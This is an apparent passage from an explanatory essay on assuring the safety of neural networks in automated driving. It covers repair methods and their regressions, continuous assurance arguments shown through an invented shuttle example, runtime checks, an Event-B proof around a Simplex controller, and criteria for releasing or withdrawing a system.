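Retraining gives the best accuracy but causes about 400 new failures, compared with about 40 for NeuRecover. If someone has to investigate every failure and justify it to a safety reviewer, having fewer new failures may matter more than the extra accuracy. However, NeuRecover fixed only about 16 of the 339 targeted errors.

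Retraining was the better choice when any improvement was acceptable. On one set of traffic signs, it repaired 45.7 per cent of errors and broke 1.1 per cent of correct answers, while NeuRecover repaired 13.4 per cent, broke 1.7 per cent and reduced overall accuracy. Tokui and colleagues recommend NeuRecover for cases where regressions have serious consequences or some errors matter much more than others. At an informal workshop, practitioners from more than ten companies told them that such cases exist, and misreading a stop sign was one example.

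In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, a case study first presented in 2023, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified NeuRecover on 10,186 car images that Fujitsu had collected for security applications. They wanted no regressions for the chosen type of image. They tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each, and achieved this for cars seen from the front or back, but not for partly hidden cars. When they required no regressions in either the training or the test data, the number of repairs fell to about zero or one. They also point out that engineers can repair only known failures, and that preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult.

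### Repairing several errors at once

A driving system has many dangerous errors, and fixing one may worsen another. In March 2023, the National Institute of Informatics and Kyushu University announced a set of techniques for this problem. The institute's method, DistRep, finds a separate repair for each type of error, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a motorcyclist or a train for a bus. It then merges the repairs, giving priority to the riskier errors. The institute's poster *AI Repair Techniques* (2023) reports that the merged network did better than one repaired for all the errors at once.

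The researchers tested DistRep on a prototype safety benchmark they had drawn up with people from car companies. The benchmark sorts 12 types of misclassification into three risk levels and combines them into one risk score. The announcement reports that repair across several types succeeded, but does not state how far the score fell. Kyushu University contributed a method that changes the network's structure as well as its weights.

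Later work extended repair to other kinds of network. In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repaired networks that control physical machines. They used a specification of how the whole system should behave, so they did not need the correct output at each moment. In 2025, Ishikawa and four co-authors presented a repair method for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every part of an image as road, pedestrian and so on. Aisin, a car parts maker that employs one of the co-authors, says in *Our paper was presented at the 32nd IEEE International Conference on Software* that the method makes targeted changes to weights where methods designed for classification fall short.

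Researchers have also repaired transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repaired image-classifying transformers on 18 sets of errors. On average, they fixed 74.7 per cent of the target errors and broke 1.5 per cent of correct answers, compared with 17.1 per cent and 0.2 per cent for Arachne.

But these percentages have very different bases. In its best case, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 target errors in the test set and broke 0.9 per cent, or about 80 images. In its most damaging case, it fixed about 12 of 13 and broke nearly 500. Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable. It could be if the 12 fixed errors involved pedestrians and the 500 new ones were confusions between types of tree, but we can't judge that from the two percentages alone.

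By the end of Engineerable AI, the driving benchmark had 16 measures of different misclassifications. The final report says the team improved more than half of them while keeping within the necessary constraints. This is better evidence for controlled repair than a higher average would be, though some of the 16 may not have improved. JST gave the project an A in its evaluation and said that applying the techniques in the field and providing practical tools were still important next steps.

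### Who chooses the partitions

Kuwajima and Ishikawa leave the choice of partitions to engineers and domain experts, and the driving benchmark came from a working group that included car companies. These people know a lot about accidents but also have an interest in the result, and the invented example shows how much better a convenient split can make a detector look. Pedestrians had no obvious part in the choice. Ishikawa (2025), in *Tailoring AI Systems to Meet Requirements*, writes that AI systems must address whatever is critical to their stakeholders as well as general requirements, so it matters who counts as a stakeholder.

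Situations that nobody listed are harder to handle. Some are already in the data, inside a larger partition. If 50 of the 9,600 daytime images show people in wheelchairs and the detector misses all of them, daytime recall can still be 97 per cent. Someone who reviews the failures may notice the pattern and add a partition.

Some failures occur in situations that are missing from the data. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 images has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random test set of 10,000. If it is absent, neither the average score nor the score on any partition of the test set can reveal the failure. Kuwajima and Ishikawa's use of operational data helps only after the system has encountered the situation and someone has recognised the failure.

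An earlier method from Kyushu University partly addresses failures that engineers cannot describe. According to the 2023 announcement, it takes images that caused failures in use and copies their visual style, such as an unfamiliar kind of noise, onto the training images, without anyone having to describe the pattern. But this method also depends on failures that have already happened. For a car, the first failure may be a collision, so the rest of the vehicle has to be able to cope when the detector encounters something nobody has listed.

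## Assurance arguments and the safety of the whole system

An assurance case for the fare calculator can rest partly on proof, because an engineer can work out from the code what the program will charge in a case nobody has tested. Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018), in *Continuous Argument Engineering*, start from the problem that nobody can logically deduce what a learned component can or cannot do, or how it will behave on untested inputs. Systems with such components also tend to work in the real world, where the requirements and the surroundings are uncertain too.

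Engineers can still write an assurance case for a machine learning system, but the step from "it worked on these 10,000 images" to "it will work on this road" is a judgement that later evidence may overturn. Ishikawa and Matsuno propose to accept this uncertainty as intrinsic and to keep analysing, managing and updating the argument. Conventional assurance cases also change, usually because somebody has modified the system or found a fault, but under this approach engineers plan for revision from the start.

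### How an observation reopens a claim

Suppose that the bus company wants to run a driverless shuttle. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians on one route, by day, at up to 20 km/h. An invented argument for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence at release | After the first winter |
|---|---|---|
| The camera finds at least 96% of pedestrians within 30 m | 97% found in 9,600 daytime images | Still true of those images |
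| If the camera misses someone, a separate laser scanner stops the shuttle | 500 successful trials with dummies | Three more successes, on the road |
| The test images cover the conditions on the route | A four-week survey in June | Reopened |

In December, the scanner stops the shuttle three times for people the camera has missed, each time with the sun low behind them. The June survey did not include low sun, so the claim about coverage fails. The camera's 97 per cent is still correct, but it no longer describes the route. The three stops add evidence for the claim about the scanner, which also matters more now because the scanner may be the only protection at that time of day. The company could suspend the late afternoon service, collect and test images with low sun, and close the coverage claim again if the results are good enough.

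The written argument makes it easy to see which claim the three stops affect, but somebody still has to notice that the stops have something in common and connect them with a survey from June. That is unlikely if the people running the shuttle never see the argument. Yutaka Matsuno later worked on this gap between developers and operators. *Dependability Assurance of Machine Learning Systems by DevOps Assurance Cases* (Matsuno, 2023) describes a method and tool for keeping one assurance case across development and operation. The method is meant for safety-critical systems, but its trial was modest. Matsuno used the method and tool while building small robots for communicating remotely with a laboratory, found several obstacles to practical use, and then began joint research with a self-driving start-up.

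### Recording what the test data contain

To argue that the test images cover the route, engineers need a record of what the images contain. Ishikawa (2018) proposed MLQ, a framework for keeping this kind of record, in *Concepts in Quality Assessment for Machine Learning*. MLQ provides concepts for describing assessment activities and the evidence they produce, so that engineers can build arguments from them.

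In a 2019 poster that cites this work, Ishikawa and colleagues give an example record in which one camera image has the attributes "sunrise" and "cloudy", and a set of images includes 2,000 misty ones. The record also shows the basis for an attribute, such as a weather report, and the confidence in it (in this case, "middle"). A weather report covers a whole district, so some of the 2,000 "misty" images may show a clear street, which makes them weaker support for a claim about mist than 2,000 images known to be misty.

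Ishikawa, Matsuno and Tokumoto brought attributes into continuous argument engineering in 2019. They treated the attributes as an explicit but partial specification, tested a trained network on each one separately, and found a weakness that nobody could have predicted.

The poster shows why the results need regular updating. Adding artificially varied training images raises overall accuracy from 78 to 82 per cent, but the model's weak areas change and become more numerous, so an engineer who had dealt with the old ones would have to start again. In the poster's sample argument, the claim that the image recognition is reliable enough in its weak areas is labelled "Open".

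### Searching for errors that cause danger

A model's accuracy never reaches 100 per cent, so a team can go on improving it forever. In their 2019 article, Ishikawa and Tokumoto therefore recommend evaluating the whole system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a car far ahead will not necessarily hit it. At 50 km/h, the self-driving car travels about 7 m in half a second. Failing to recognise the other car for that long hardly matters if it is 150 m away, but may cause a crash if it is 15 m away.

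They describe a method, developed by other researchers, that looks only for recognition errors with dangerous results. It alternates between checking the whole driving system and searching for images that the network gets wrong. The system check might show, for instance, that missing a car is dangerous only within 40 m at a certain speed. The image search can then focus on cars at those distances, and a further check shows whether the errors it finds would lead to a collision. The method uses computer-generated images, so the exact distance to the car in each one is known.

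This is a better use of effort than hunting for every possible mistake, but it finds only dangers that the simulation can reproduce. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that synthetic images may not match the real environment closely enough for engineers to discover all the conditions that cause errors.

Some protection has to operate while the system is running. Ishikawa and Tokumoto note that it is difficult in principle to guarantee that a learned component's output stays within a given range, so engineers need to enforce the range afterwards with ordinary code. A few lines can block an impossible steering angle from a network, but they cannot catch a plausible angle that is wrong, or a salary recommendation that is within the normal range but lower because the employee is a woman.

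The article also recommends monitoring the range and distribution of individual inputs, and the relations between them, as well as overall performance, because this makes problems easier to trace. Monitoring inputs can also give an earlier warning. A program could detect the unusual glare in the December images at once, whereas the bus company would not learn that the camera's recall had fallen until someone had labelled them.

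Burton and Herd are cautious about such detectors. Engineers first have to define which inputs count as unfamiliar, which is hard if they cannot fully describe the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so it is difficult to measure how many the detector catches. A network can also fail on an image that looks ordinary.

A team can retrain its model continually on the latest data to keep up with changing inputs. Ishikawa and Tokumoto point out that bad data can then produce a bad model, so a team that automates retraining must also automate data selection, evaluation and testing.

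### A proof around a learned controller

Output checks put simple code that engineers understand around a network they don't understand. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) take this idea much further in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* and prove that the surrounding part works.

Their car uses an existing design called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A baseline controller follows a simple rule that engineers can analyse, and a decision module chooses between the two controllers in every control cycle. The car has to pull over in four stages: prepare to merge, change to the middle lane, change to the shoulder, and stop at a target.

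In Event-B, engineers describe a system through variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every event. They start with an abstract model and add detail in steps, proving each time that the new model respects the previous one. For the final stage of pulling over, the central invariant is

*x*ₜ − *x* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*),

where *x*ₜ is the position of the target, *x* and *v* are the car's position and speed, and *b* is its deceleration under comfortable braking. The left side is the distance remaining and the right side is the distance the car needs to stop.

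The first model requires only that the car somehow keeps to this condition. The second introduces the two controllers and the switching rule, and the third specifies how the baseline controller cruises and then brakes. Kobayashi and colleagues derived the switching rule by trying to prove that the invariant always holds. The advanced controller stays in charge only if the car could accelerate as hard as possible for two more cycles and still stop at the target.

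Suppose a cycle lasts one second, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and both its maximum acceleration and its comfortable braking are 2 m/s². Two seconds of full acceleration would take it 24 m and raise its speed to 14 m/s, from which it needs 49 m to stop, for a total of 73 m. With 80 m left, the advanced controller keeps control. With 70 m left, it gets one last cycle, in which the car can at worst travel 11 m and reach 12 m/s. The baseline controller then has 59 m, so it cruises for 23 m and brakes over the remaining 36 m.

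This works without anyone knowing how the neural network chooses its actions. For the final stage, Kobayashi and colleagues proved that in every cycle the car is not past the target, keeps to the speed limit and can still stop at the target with comfortable braking. For the change to the shoulder, they proved that it also keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. They explain how to model the two earlier stages, but the case studies cover only the change to the shoulder and the final stage.

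The results depend on several assumptions:

- The other cars drive at constant speed. The formula for the safe distance allows for emergency braking by the car ahead, but the proof that the baseline controller preserves that distance relies on constant speed.
- Changing lanes takes a fixed, known time.
- The car's sensors make no errors.
- The advanced controller obeys the speed limit and the physical limits on acceleration and braking. The model simply requires this of its output, so the switching rule does not enforce the speed limit.

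The proof also covers a model of the control cycle, not the code in a car. Kobayashi and colleagues had to complete every proof step by hand because the automatic provers handled the model's real numbers poorly. Doing this for hundreds of traffic scenarios would be expensive for a manufacturer.

Conventional proof therefore still works for a system containing a component that nobody can prove correct, provided that the component only makes suggestions and something simpler can overrule it in time. The assumption about sensors is the hardest to meet. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, so if the estimated position of the target could be wrong by 2 m, the car would behave as though the gap were 2 m shorter. But a margin works only for errors with a known limit. If a learned detector misses the car ahead completely, the decision module has no distance to correct. The proof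 therefore works much better for a neural network that plans the driving than for one that interprets the sensor data, where the evidence is still test results.

### Tracing a failure to its source

A specification for the whole system is also useful when a neural controller fails. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Ishikawa co-wrote, uses one as an indirect test oracle, as the earlier work on repairing controllers did. One requirement for adaptive cruise control is that for 50 seconds the gap to the car in front must be at least 10 m plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds, or 38 m at 20 m/s.

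SpectAcle runs a set of simulated tests and estimates how strongly each weight in the network influenced each decision. In failed tests, it counts only the decisions made before the car broke the requirement. A weight looks suspicious if it was often among the most influential ones in failed tests and seldom in successful ones. One of the formulas for scoring this is

*s* = *f*₁ / (*f*₁ + *f*₀ + *p*₁),

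where *f*₁ and *f*₀ count the decisions in failed tests in which the weight was and was not influential, and *p*₁ counts those in successful tests in which it was. In the paper's toy example, one weight has *f*₁ = 4, *f*₀ = 0 and *p*₁ = 1, so it scores 0.8. The other was never influential in a failed test and scores zero. SpectAcle usually did better when it gave more importance to decisions made shortly before the failure.

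Lyu and colleagues evaluated SpectAcle on 6,067 faulty systems, mostly made by changing between one and five weights in small controllers that had passed all their tests. They conclude that it can find most of the faults, but this depends on how many weights an engineer is willing to examine. They averaged the results over lists of suspect weights containing up to 20 per cent of a network's weights. With one of the best settings, SpectAcle found between 15 and 61 per cent of the changed weights, depending on the system, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing. A simpler method did better on one cruise controller.

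They then tried to repair 12 of the faulty controllers by adjusting the suspicious weights. Eleven then passed all 100 tests, and the other improved from 53 passes to 82. The trial was favourable because the repair targeted those same 100 tests. The researchers also used the shortest list of suspicious weights that included every changed weight, which they could identify only because they had planted the faults. Bad training data may affect far more than five weights. An engineer who used SpectAcle after a real failure would still need new tests before closing the claim reopened by that failure.

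### When to release and when to withdraw

If every claim can be reopened, it is not obvious that the bus company should ever start running the shuttle. Burton and Herd, following earlier work by Hawkins and others, separate three kinds of confidence in an assurance argument: confidence in the context (whether the route is as described), in the evidence (whether the scanner trials were sound) and in the inference (whether the claims, if true, would make the shuttle safe). Statistics help mainly with the evidence.

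If the scanner fails with probability *p*, the chance of 500 successful trials in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.6 per cent, so the company cannot rule out a failure rate of that size even though all 500 trials succeeded. At that failure rate, if the camera misses 4 per cent of people and the two fail independently, both could miss the same person about once in 4,200 encounters. If the camera misses half the people in low sun, both could miss the same person about once in 330 encounters in those conditions. If glare affects the scanner too, the failures are not independent, and multiplying the two rates gives the wrong answer. The company could not discover this from trials on a cloudy day, however many it ran.

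Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if engineers understand the system well, even in an uncertain environment, or if the task is simple and well defined, even with an opaque network. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A deep network steering a car through any city in any weather seems to fit that description. A convincing argument is more likely for a slow shuttle on one route, because the company has removed much of the uncertainty by restricting the service. But Burton and Herd say the field needs better ways to measure complexity, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a convincing argument is possible for a given product.

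On this view, an argument that may change later can justify a release if every claim it needs is closed for the conditions in which the system will operate. The claim labelled "Open" on Ishikawa's poster does not meet this condition. If nobody has shown that the detector is reliable enough in its weak areas, the operator has to keep it out of them or protect people in some other way.

Another risk of revisable arguments, which Ishikawa and Tokumoto raise in their 2019 article, is that people revise them to fit whatever happened. Engineers who see the results before setting the acceptance criteria may adjust the criteria to match, and a team that can run the same test set repeatedly may tune the model until it passes. Some engineers would therefore use a test set only once, for the final decision. The company should likewise decide before the first winter after release how many missed pedestrians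 would make it stop.

Ten thousand hours of safe driving are evidence about the network that did the driving, but an update that repairs the network may introduce new faults. Burton and Herd want developers to show that a change made to improve one property does not unacceptably damage others. Without that, each update invalidates part of the evidence for release.

They also write that new evidence or a failed assumption may lead to restrictions or removal from service until engineers can construct a new argument with enough confidence. They set no numerical thresholds. A collision is an obvious trigger, but near misses could provide an earlier one. Suppose the shuttle's argument assumed two emergency stops by the scanner in 1,000 hours, and there were eight. If the assumption were right, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 900 such periods, so the company should act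 before anyone is hurt.

The choice between restricting the service and withdrawing it depends on whether anyone can tell what went wrong. If all eight stops happened in low sun, the company can cancel the late afternoon runs and keep the rest of its safety argument. If the stops have nothing in common, the company cannot tell which conditions are still safe and should withdraw the shuttle.
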